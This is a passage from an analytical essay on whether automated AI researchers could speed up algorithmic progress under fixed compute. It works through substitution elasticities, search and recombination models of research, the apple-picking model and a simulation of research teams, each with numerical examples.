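In the Forethought note, Davidson applies Jones's idea to AI. If millions of AI researchers arrived at once, progress would at first speed up only a little, because the laboratory's methods would still be designed for scarce staff. The AI researchers would then redesign research around scarce chips. Industries take years or decades to make such changes, but Davidson thinks fast-thinking AI systems might need only days or weeks. In that case, outsiders might simply observe a ρ close to 0.

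For this to work, laboratories must be able to change their methods freely, good compute-saving methods must exist, AI researchers must find them without using much compute, and all of it must happen quickly.

AI labs can probably change methods more freely than factories can. In one family of models that Jones discusses, a firm fixes the number of workers per machine when it builds the machine, so an industry can adjust only as it replaces its equipment. *Appropriate Technology and the Labour Share* (León-Ledesma and Satchi, 2015) similarly attributes short-run complementarity to the cost of switching techniques. Chips are more adaptable, since the same cluster can run one large experiment this week and a thousand small ones next week.

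It is much less clear whether enough compute-saving methods exist. On the square-root curve, a thousandfold rise in labor requires each experiment chip to support 32 times as much research effort as it does now. Davidson gives an extreme example, which he thinks came from Ryan Greenblatt, in which AI researchers work through a neural network's arithmetic in their heads instead of running the experiment. He concedes that this is not feasible and uses it only to show that strict complementarity fails in the limit. Because AI researchers also run on chips, and a large model performs billions of calculations to produce a single word, a laboratory that tried this would use far more compute than it saved.

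Ordinary improvements are a better guide. The number of near-frontier experiments has fallen 7- to 64-fold over the past decade. If those are the experiments that count, researchers may already have made up for the fall by learning more from smaller runs. That gain would be about the right size, but it took ten years, during which total compute grew enormously.

Finding new methods may itself take compute. Cunningham and colleagues argue that nobody has a stock of algorithms that would lead to superintelligence given enough chips because a laboratory short of compute has no reason to look for them and couldn't test them. Compute-saving algorithms are more promising, because a laboratory with fixed chips would want them and could test them on the small runs they are meant for. Academic laboratories already do some of this work. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that rapid self-improvement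 on fixed compute may be possible only through such a shift in the aim of research, which economists call "directed technical change".

The speed of the search depends on the size of the tests. Suppose the imagined laboratory has tried 1,000 ways of doing research and, with v at 2, needs to have tried 100,000 to keep following the envelope through the next tenfold rise in labor. Its 70,000 experiment chips allow 700 near-frontier experiments a year. If judging each method takes one near-frontier experiment, the search takes about 140 years. If a test a thousandth of that size is enough, it takes about seven weeks. Faster thinking doesn't shorten the tests, so "days or weeks" is plausible only if researchers can judge a method with little compute.

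Even a laboratory that adjusted completely would only reach Cobb-Douglas (ρ = 0). That removes the ceiling fixed compute puts on research output, but with fixed compute and equal weights, a self-sustaining acceleration still needs a return to research above 2. Davidson concludes from the argument only that values of ρ very close to 0 should be taken as seriously as the estimated ones. That seems reasonable for a laboratory with years to adjust, but optimistic for one with months.

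### A surge and then a stall

Substitution could also get harder. Researchers would first drop wasteful experiments, then shrink the rest, and eventually have only the experiments they need. Whitfill raised this possibility in a forum discussion of his paper with Wu. He wrote that if σ starts above 1 and falls, progress may explode for a while and then fizzle once σ drops below 1.

Suppose σ is 2 until labor has grown 100-fold and 0.5 afterwards. Compute is fixed, labor and compute start with equal weights, and the return to research (r) is 1.2. Labor again grows in step with algorithmic efficiency, so progress speeds up while r × ε is above 1, where ε is the elasticity of effort with respect to labor.

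| Labor | Effort if σ stays at 2 | Effort if σ falls to 0.5 | r × ε if σ falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| × 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.6 |
| × 10 | 4.3 | 4.3 | 0.91 |
| × 100 | 30 | 30 | 1.09 |
| × 1,000 | 266 | 166 | 0.6 |
| × 1,000,000 | 250,500 | 332 | 0.001 |

Progress speeds up only while labor is between 25 and 200 times its starting level, a span of three doublings. A forecaster who measured everything correctly when labor had risen a hundredfold would find that labor and compute were substitutes and that the feedback loop was accelerating, and would see no sign of the coming stall. Even so, the laboratory ends with more than 300 times its original research effort.

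Jones's model produces a similar stall if the laboratory stops finding techniques. Effort follows the square-root curve until the stock of techniques runs out and then stays flat. If every new technique needs a test on a fixed number of chips, the stock grows at a steady rate no matter how many AI researchers propose candidates.

Some evidence suggests that AI agents use up easy improvements quickly. In the METR test on training a small language model, their returns fell much faster than those of human contributors, whose labor, by their own estimates, cost about $2,500 for each one percent speed-up. Cunningham and colleagues connect this to an "apple-picking" model of research, in which agents soon pick the apples on the low branches and gain almost nothing from further search. However, the curve for agents comes from a single run, and it reflects the skill of current systems as well as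 the number of improvements left to find, so a more capable agent might find more.

### Growth spurts

Progress can also stall when labor and compute substitute for each other perfectly well, if AI improves only part of the system. Cunningham and colleagues consider it very likely that AI will help more with some parts of model training than with others. They illustrate this with two necessary processes, such as pretraining and post-training, whose compute costs add up. Since efficiency is the inverse of compute cost,

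1/A = 1/A1 + 1/A2

where A1 and A2 are the efficiencies of the two processes. Suppose AI improves only A2, and A1 stays fixed. As A2 rises, its process accounts for a smaller and smaller share of the cost, and further gains in it hardly affect A. Computer engineers know the same arithmetic as Amdahl's law.

If AI makes a process that takes 90 percent of the compute ten times as efficient every year, overall efficiency rises 5.3-fold in the first year, 1.7-fold in the second and 8 percent in the third. The total gain can never exceed tenfold, or twofold if the process takes half of the compute. Rapid growth continues only if AI also learns to improve the process that uses the rest of the compute.

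Some parts of the system may also have little room for improvement. If a kernel, a small program that does calculations on a chip, already runs at 50 percent of the possible efficiency, its efficiency can at most double. Other algorithms have improved by orders of magnitude and may keep improving. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where checking a result takes few resources, as in making finished models run faster, and least where it takes many, as in designing new model architectures. An observer who saw only the fast-improving parts would overestimate how long the speed-up could last.

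Efficiency gains sometimes multiply, though. Cleaner training data may reduce the number of training steps, and a better kernel reduces the compute each step takes, so a thousandfold gain in either one would raise overall efficiency a thousandfold. If the two parts instead used equal amounts of compute that added together, the same gain would at most double overall efficiency.

### Many routes to progress

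Davidson's "many routes" reply is that researchers will move to whichever way of improving AI needs the least compute. This extends the hopeful case to parts of research that can replace one another. Each route has its own ρ, and the sceptic has to show that compute limits every route.

The reply is strong if the best route is already a substantial part of research and weak if it is a minor one. Suppose total research effort is the sum of the effort from two routes, the main one with ρ = −0.4 and the other Cobb-Douglas. Compute is fixed, and labor and compute have equal weights within each route. If the second route supplies 10 percent of today's effort, it overtakes the main one when labor has grown about 2,000-fold. If it supplies 1 percent, labor must grow about 300,000-fold. A route with a low ceiling, like the kernel, would reach its limit long before then.

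The routes must also be true alternatives. If a laboratory has to test every improvement in a large training run before relying on it, the routes share a bottleneck and the choice between them helps much less. Software built around an existing model can avoid this test, but a new training method probably can't.

### Measuring the response directly

Because of these possibilities, Cunningham and colleagues decline to choose a formula for how people, AI systems and experiments combine. They argue that its shape depends on the returns to intelligence and on how AI systems differ from human researchers, and that nobody understands either well. Knowing whether progress is accelerating now requires only measuring how research effort currently responds to better AI, which laboratories might be able to do without that understanding. They recommend tracking the whole loop over time and extrapolating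 to when it might cross the threshold.

This avoids assuming a σ that nobody can defend. But a measurement applies only to the time when it is taken, and in the surge-and-stall example r × ε is 0.6 both before and after the surge. Forecasting still requires some assumption about how the response will change, which means choosing a formula.

Repeated measurements would reveal more. Suppose labor's share of research spending, s, equals the elasticity of effort to labor. Then between any two dates

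ρ = change in ln[s / (1 − s)] ÷ change in ln(L / E)

If labor's share fell from 41 to 35 percent while labor per chip tripled, ρ would be about −0.23 over that range and σ about 0.81. Calculating σ separately for successive periods would show whether it rises or falls over time.

A change of method would produce a recognizable pattern in the same series. In one of Jones's simulations, capital's share of income drifts down while the economy keeps a technique and jumps up when it adopts a new one. In the laboratory with ρ = −0.4, labor's share would fall from 50 to 6 percent as labor grew a thousandfold under today's technique, then return to 50 percent after a switch to the technique that suits the new mix. If labor's share fell for years without recovering, that would be good evidence that AI researchers had not found a way around scarce compute.

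## Research as search, sampling and recombination

Jones's account of the long run treats techniques as random draws, from which a firm picks the one that suits it best. Other economists have built models of research on this idea, in which researchers try many things, most of which fail, and keep the best. These models do not require an elasticity of substitution between labor and compute. They separate having an idea from testing it, so they suit a laboratory where AI produces ideas at almost no cost but every test still needs chips.

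### Only the best draw counts

Evenson and Kislev (1976), in *A Stochastic Model of Applied Research*, started from plant breeding. A sugarcane breeder tests many seedlings and keeps the best variety, so the highest yield matters and the average doesn't. Suppose yields start at some minimum and follow an exponential distribution above it. The expected best of n seedlings is then

minimum + average excess over the minimum × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n)

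The tenth seedling adds a tenth of the average excess, and the thousandth adds a thousandth.

Records from a breeding station in Barbados show a similar decline. Between 1929 and 1939, its older program, which relied on random crosses, tested about 13,000 seedlings for every successful variety. A newer program crossed plants deliberately to strengthen the traits breeders wanted. It needed 1,800 seedlings for each of its first five successes and 2,700 for each of the next nine.

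In Evenson and Kislev's model, applied research is a search within one distribution, and basic research moves the search to a better one. Without basic research, applied research eventually stops because the expected gain from another trial falls below its cost. If both continue at constant rates, technology in the long run improves as fast as basic research raises the distribution. Extra trials put technology further ahead of basic knowledge but don't make it improve faster in the long run, so AI that only multiplied the number of trials would bring a one-time gain.

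That gain depends on the upper tail of the distribution, which describes how common very good ideas are. The table gives the expected best draw for a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, an exponential distribution with mean 1, and a Pareto distribution in which the chance of exceeding x is 1/x².

| Number of draws | Normal | Exponential | Pareto |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
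| 100 | 2.5 | 5.2 | 18 |
| 10,000 | 3.9 | 9.8 | 177 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.9 | 14.4 | 1,772 |

Each hundredfold increase in draws multiplies the Pareto result by about ten, adds 4.6 to the exponential result, and adds a shrinking amount to the normal one. *Recipes and Economic Growth* (Jones, 2022) shows that, in general, the best of K draws grows as a power of K for a Pareto tail, as the logarithm of K for an exponential tail, and as the square root of the logarithm of K for a normal tail.

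After K draws, the next one has about a 1 in K chance of beating the best so far, whatever the distribution. The tail affects only the size of the improvement. If the imagined laboratory's 700 near-frontier experiments a year were random draws from an unchanging distribution, it would expect about seven record-breaking results in the first year and 0.7 in the second. A steady flow of records requires the number of draws to grow exponentially. Kortum (1997), in *Research, Patenting, and Technological Change*, uses this logic to explain why patenting and productivity growth in the United States stayed roughly constant over four decades while research employment rose sixfold.

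### Which tail gives the Jones equation

The Pareto case reproduces the Jones equation. Suppose the chance that a new idea exceeds the current level of algorithmic efficiency, A, is proportional to A^(−β), and a laboratory makes draws in proportion to R^λ. A fraction A^(−β) of those draws beats the current level, and a typical successful draw beats it by an amount proportional to A. Multiplying the three terms gives

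dA/dt = constant × R^λ × A^(1−β)

The idea difficulty β is now the thickness of the tail of the distribution that ideas are drawn from. With an exponential tail, the typical gain doesn't grow with A, so even if the number of draws grows exponentially, A rises by only a constant amount each year and its growth rate falls towards zero.

Taken literally, this derivation fits AI badly. A return to research of 1.2 and a λ of 0.5 imply a β of 0.42. In a Pareto distribution with that exponent, 38 percent of the ideas that beat the current best would be at least ten times better, and only 16 percent would be less than 1.5 times better. But most of the inventions in Gundlach and colleagues' reconstruction improved efficiency by less than a factor of 1.5. In the nanoGPT speedrun, a public competition to train a small model quickly, 77 records have cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.4 minutes,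 an average gain of under 5 percent per record.

AI algorithms seem to improve through many small gains that build on one another, not through one draw that replaces everything before it. The Pareto explanation could still hold if efficiency has many components, each with its own search, because a large gain in one would raise overall efficiency only a little. But the Jones equation can also describe progress well for reasons unrelated to best draws.

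### New ideas from old ones

Kortum's draws are independent, whereas real inventions often combine existing ones. Martin Weitzman's *Recombinant Growth* (1998) models new ideas as combinations of existing ideas. A laboratory that can use or leave out each of twenty techniques has about a million possible combinations, and with thirty techniques it has about a billion. Weitzman therefore argues that the capacity to process potential ideas into usable form ultimately limits growth, since there will always be more of them than anyone can process.

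Most combinations are worthless, but Jones shows that their number can make up for a thin tail in the distribution of their productivity. With N ingredients there are 2^N recipes, so the logarithm of the number of draws is proportional to N. The best draw from an exponential distribution then grows in proportion to N, and if N grows by 3 percent a year, so does productivity. A normal tail gives half that rate. Steady growth no longer needs a Pareto tail, but the tail must roughly match the growth in combinations. Tails somewhat thicker than the exponential and normal make growth explode, and much thinner ones let it fade.

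This version still uses the Jones equation, but to describe how fast researchers add ingredients. It keeps the stepping-on-toes effect and the possibility that earlier work makes later work easier or harder.

Jones derives a test that distinguishes his version from Kortum's. In Kortum's, draws come from a Pareto distribution, so new ideas are large and a constant number each year sustains growth. In Jones's, the distribution has thin tails, so new ideas are small and their number must rise exponentially to sustain growth. Jones finds that patents, breakthrough patents and academic publications have all risen substantially, which fits his version, though patents are an unreliable count of ideas. The small steps of the speedrun also fit it.

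The model has a serious gap for a laboratory with fixed chips, because it assumes that researchers learn the value of every recipe their ingredients allow, and each new ingredient doubles the number of recipes. If each evaluation takes a near-frontier experiment, the imagined laboratory's 700 tests a year would cover all combinations of nine techniques in the first year, but only twelve techniques after ten years. Even if labor were free, researchers could list the combinations but wouldn't learn their values by doing so. Jones's result holds for this laboratory only if researchers can judge nearly all the recipes without running them.

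### Ranking ideas before testing them

Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence and Scientific Discovery*, center their model on that judgment. They object that Jones's formulation depends on evaluating every one of a vast set of possibilities. In their model, AI predicts each candidate's chance of success, and researchers test the candidates from most to least likely to succeed. They stop at the first success, or when the expected value of the next test falls below its cost. The model is mainly meant for drugs and materials, but a candidate could also be an untried change to a training method.

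Suppose ten candidates are worth testing, and each has a 10 percent chance of success. The search succeeds 65 percent of the time and uses 6.5 tests on average. If a better predictor finds ten candidates with a 20 percent chance each, the search succeeds 89 percent of the time and uses 4.5 tests on average, so in this example better thinking directly replaces experiments.

In the model, a better predictor can increase or reduce testing, because it may reveal more candidates that are worth a test or rule most of them out. If AI makes more candidates worth testing, the demand for experiment chips rises just as the cost of thinking falls. Agrawal and colleagues conclude that hypothesis generation and testing are complements, and that the gains from AI may not arrive without heavy investment in testing capacity.

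When each test either succeeds or fails, complementarity puts an upper limit on discoveries. A laboratory that runs a fixed number of tests a year can't have more successes than tests, so if its success rate is 10 percent, raising that rate can multiply its discoveries by at most ten.

A laboratory that tests candidates one at a time can stop at the first success and skip the remaining tests, but testing them all at once gives an answer sooner. Agrawal and colleagues find that slow tests favor testing in parallel and fast tests favor testing in sequence. AI researchers who think in minutes and wait weeks for a training run would therefore have a strong incentive to run many experiments at once, which would use more chips for each discovery.

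A later chapter by Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026), in *AI in Science*, divides research into four stages: choosing questions, having ideas, designing candidates and testing them. They say a bottleneck at any stage can hold back the whole process. But they write the productivity of science as the product of one term for each stage, so a tenfold gain at one stage raises the total tenfold, however weak the others are. The formula therefore implies larger gains from AI than their description does, unless the testing term falls as untested designs pile up. They also assume that human judgment will stay indispensable for some of the work over perhaps the next ten years.

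### Ten thousand proposals and one test

Ideas usually differ in quality, which makes the ceiling less strict. Suppose an idea's value is the increase it produces in the logarithm of algorithmic efficiency, standardized to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 across ideas. AI researchers write 10,000 proposals at almost no cost. A human or AI predictor scores them, and the scores have a correlation of 0.5 with the true values. The laboratory has enough chips to test only one.

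If scores and values are both normally distributed, the expected value of the top-ranked idea is the correlation times the expected best of 10,000 draws:

0.5 × 3.85 = 1.9

To do as well without a predictor, the laboratory would have to test 23 random ideas and keep the best. The proposals and the predictor together therefore replace 22 experiments.

The table changes one thing at a time. When the laboratory runs several tests, it tests the top-ranked ideas and keeps the best.

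| Proposals | Correlation | Tests | Expected value of the idea kept | Random ideas it would take to match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.9 | 23 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.5 | 1 | 2.4 | 80 |
| 10,000 | 0.7 | 1 | 2.7 | 170 |
| 10,000 | 0.5 | 10 | 3.0 | 470 |
| 10,000 | 0.5 | 100 | 3.5 | 3,000 |

Generating a hundred times as many proposals adds less value than using a modestly better predictor, and running nine more tests adds more than either. Raising the predictor's correlation from 0.5 to 0.6 is worth about as much as having thirty times the proposals. AI labor therefore helps far more by judging ideas than by producing them. The AI Futures Project calls this ability to judge ideas research taste. But even a perfect predictor would only double the value of the top pick, to 3.85.

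If proposals are free, the value of the best one has no ceiling here, because the expected maximum of draws from a normal distribution keeps rising with the number of draws. But it rises more slowly than any power of that number. At 10,000 proposals, a 1 percent increase in their number raises the value of the best one by about 0.06 percent, and at a million by about 0.04 percent. Doubling the value reached at 10,000 proposals takes about ten billion times as many.

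This is a worse outcome for AI labor than the formulas with a ceiling predict at any scale a laboratory could reach. A thousandfold rise in labor multiplied research effort by 4.9 under CES with ρ = −0.4, but a thousandfold rise in proposals, from 10,000 to ten million, raises the value of the chosen proposal by only 38 percent. The gain is much larger for a laboratory that starts with fewer proposals, since going from 10 to 10,000 would multiply that value by 2.5.

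The tail of the distribution matters even more. If the predictable part of an idea's value had a Pareto tail with an exponent of 2, a thousandfold rise in proposals would multiply the value of the chosen idea by about 32, the same factor as Cobb-Douglas gives with equal weights. In this model, then, whether thinking can replace compute depends on how rare excellent ideas are and how well anyone can recognize them before a test.

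### Apples within reach

All these models assume that an AI system's proposals come from the same pool as a person's. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, assume instead that some ideas are beyond a given AI system however long it searches. A robot picks apples faster and more cheaply than a person, but it reaches only part of the tree. If h is the share of apples within its reach, the share left on the tree is

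h × e^(−s_H × x_H − s_A × x_A) + (1 − h) × e^(−s_H × x_H)

where x_H and x_A are spending on people and on AI agents, and s_H and s_A are the rates at which each finds unpicked apples. Agents appear only in the part of the formula that covers the low apples.

Suppose agents can reach 30 percent of the apples and search ten times as fast as people for the same money (s_H = 0.1 and s_A = 1). It is then best to spend the first 1.35 units on agents and the rest on people, because beyond that point further spending finds more apples if it goes to people. The 1.35 units spent on agents find as many apples as 2.5 units spent on people. Spending another 1.35 units on agents adds the equivalent of only 0.8 units spent on people, a third round adds 0.2, and the total can never exceed 3.6. This illustrates Cunningham and Shetty's point that one agent can be as good as one human, but two agents are not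 as good as two humans.

If the next generation of agents could reach 60 percent of the tree, the maximum would rise from 3.6 to 9.2. Each generation therefore brings a one-time gain, whereas in the usual models a better AI system permanently speeds up progress. In this model, once agents have picked the apples they can reach, each unit of human effort removes the same proportion of the remaining apples as before.

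This has awkward consequences for measuring what AI contributes:

- Anyone who measures the gain soon after a new model arrives will see the jump and may take it for a lasting rise in the pace.
- The result depends on who worked on the problem before. In the example, agents keep up with people until each has spent about 3.4 units, starting from a tree that agents haven't touched. Starting where the plan switches to people, the same agents fall behind at once.
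- Frequent releases hide the jumps. Cunningham and Shetty expect overall progress to look smooth, partly because new models arrive quickly and partly because human discoveries open up room for agents.

METR found that Anthropic's benchmark scores rose at 1.9 times the earlier rate, which is compatible with this picture. If the picture is right, the faster rate would last only as long as each generation's reach kept growing.

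The evidence for the model comes mostly from cases where agents made real but shallow improvements. Andrej Karpathy's autoresearch project let an agent try about 700 changes to the training of a small language model over two days. About 20 worked, cutting training time by about 11 percent. Karpathy called the changes real but not yet "novel, ground-breaking" research. In the speedrun, patches made with the help of AI saved about 1 percent each, while Muon, an optimizer that people invented there, saved 21 percent. These examples date from early 2026 or before. If the model is right, later systems can find larger improvements, so the examples are better evidence of the shape of the returns than of their current limit. As of March 2026, Cunningham and Shetty's estimates of how much professional work an agent could replace on one problem range from a week to a month.

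In the version with self-improvement, the robot grows taller by eating the apples it picks. Progress sustains itself if a small increase in height brings enough new apples within reach to make the next generation's increase larger. This depends on how densely the apples hang at the robot's current height, so growth can be fast in a crowded part of the tree and stall in a bare one. Cunningham and Shetty call this version a proof of concept and do not quantify how the apples are distributed.

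These models also leave out experiment compute, which makes data on research returns hard to interpret. Returns to AI labor on a fixed stock of chips would fall if compute were the bottleneck, but they would also fall if the AI were running out of ideas it could find. More chips would revive returns in the first case but not the second. In the second case, a more capable AI model would help, as would human researchers, who can find the harder ideas with the laboratory's existing chips. Falling returns alone don't show whether a laboratory should buy hardware or wait for its next AI model.

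### Simulating research teams

Another way to avoid a smooth function is to simulate a laboratory's work step by step. *Pseudocode for the model*, an undated working document, describes one such simulation of AI progress. It starts with a pool of 10,000 possible experiments. Each has a random gain in algorithmic efficiency and random times, in weeks, for design, programming, running and analysis, all drawn from lognormal distributions, whose logarithms are normal. Ten teams work through the pool:

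1. If an experiment has finished running, the team analyzes it, and total efficiency rises by that experiment's gain.
2. Otherwise, if the team has fewer than three experiments running, it picks a new one. A team with taste T draws T experiments at random and takes the one with the highest gain for each week of staff time.
3. The team designs and programs the experiment and starts the run.

Better algorithms raise effective compute, which speeds up every step except the running time.

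The rules limit the speedup from faster work even without a CES function. Suppose a typical experiment takes four weeks of work and two weeks of running. A human team finishes one every four weeks, since it can prepare the next experiment while the last one runs. If AI does the work almost instantly, three experiments are always running, and the team finishes three every two weeks. That is six times the human rate, and faster thinking can't raise it further. The team can still make more progress by choosing better experiments, because better taste is modeled as more draws from which the team takes the best. With lognormal gains, extra draws are worth more than in the example with a normal distribution and less than with a Pareto tail.

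The details matter more than they would in a formula. The selection rule counts staff time but ignores running time, which a note in the document describes as not ideal. This may do little harm while people do the work, but once AI has made staff time trivial, running time is the scarce input, and the simulated teams still ignore it when they choose. The limit of three runs also never rises, although the notes suggest that it probably should. Either choice could change a forecast, and a reader would notice it only by studying the rules.

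### What the detail costs

The Jones equation has few parameters, and forecasters can roughly estimate the return to research from two growth rates. The search models are harder to estimate because they depend on the far tail of a distribution, where there are hardly any observations. A laboratory that has run 10,000 tests has seen about ten draws from the best 0.1%, too few to tell a normal tail from an exponential one with much confidence, yet the two give very different returns to the next million proposals.

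Plant breeding suits these models unusually well because breeding stations record how many seedlings they test and which ones succeed. Evenson and Kislev (2005) could therefore apply their model to the crop varieties of the Green Revolution. AI companies publish their successes, if anything, and almost never report how many failed experiments preceded them. The speedrun lists its records but not the attempts that failed to set one.

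The apple-picking model requires an estimate of how much of the tree an agent can reach. Nobody can observe this until the agent has stopped making progress, and by then a newer AI model has usually replaced it. The simulation is even less closely tied to data. Its constants are set so that a typical run without automation looks roughly right, and a hand-written schedule determines how much each gain in effective compute speeds up the work. Many different settings could pass that check and still give different predictions for what happens after automation.

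These models are also hard to compare, because an expected best draw, a share of apples and a count of finished experiments have no common unit. Converting any of them into a compute weight or a value of σ requires assumptions that the models were meant to avoid. However, a laboratory could calculate some of the models' quantities from its own records, such as the correlation between the scores its researchers give to proposals and the results of the tests. In the proposal example, that correlation mattered far more than the number of proposals.
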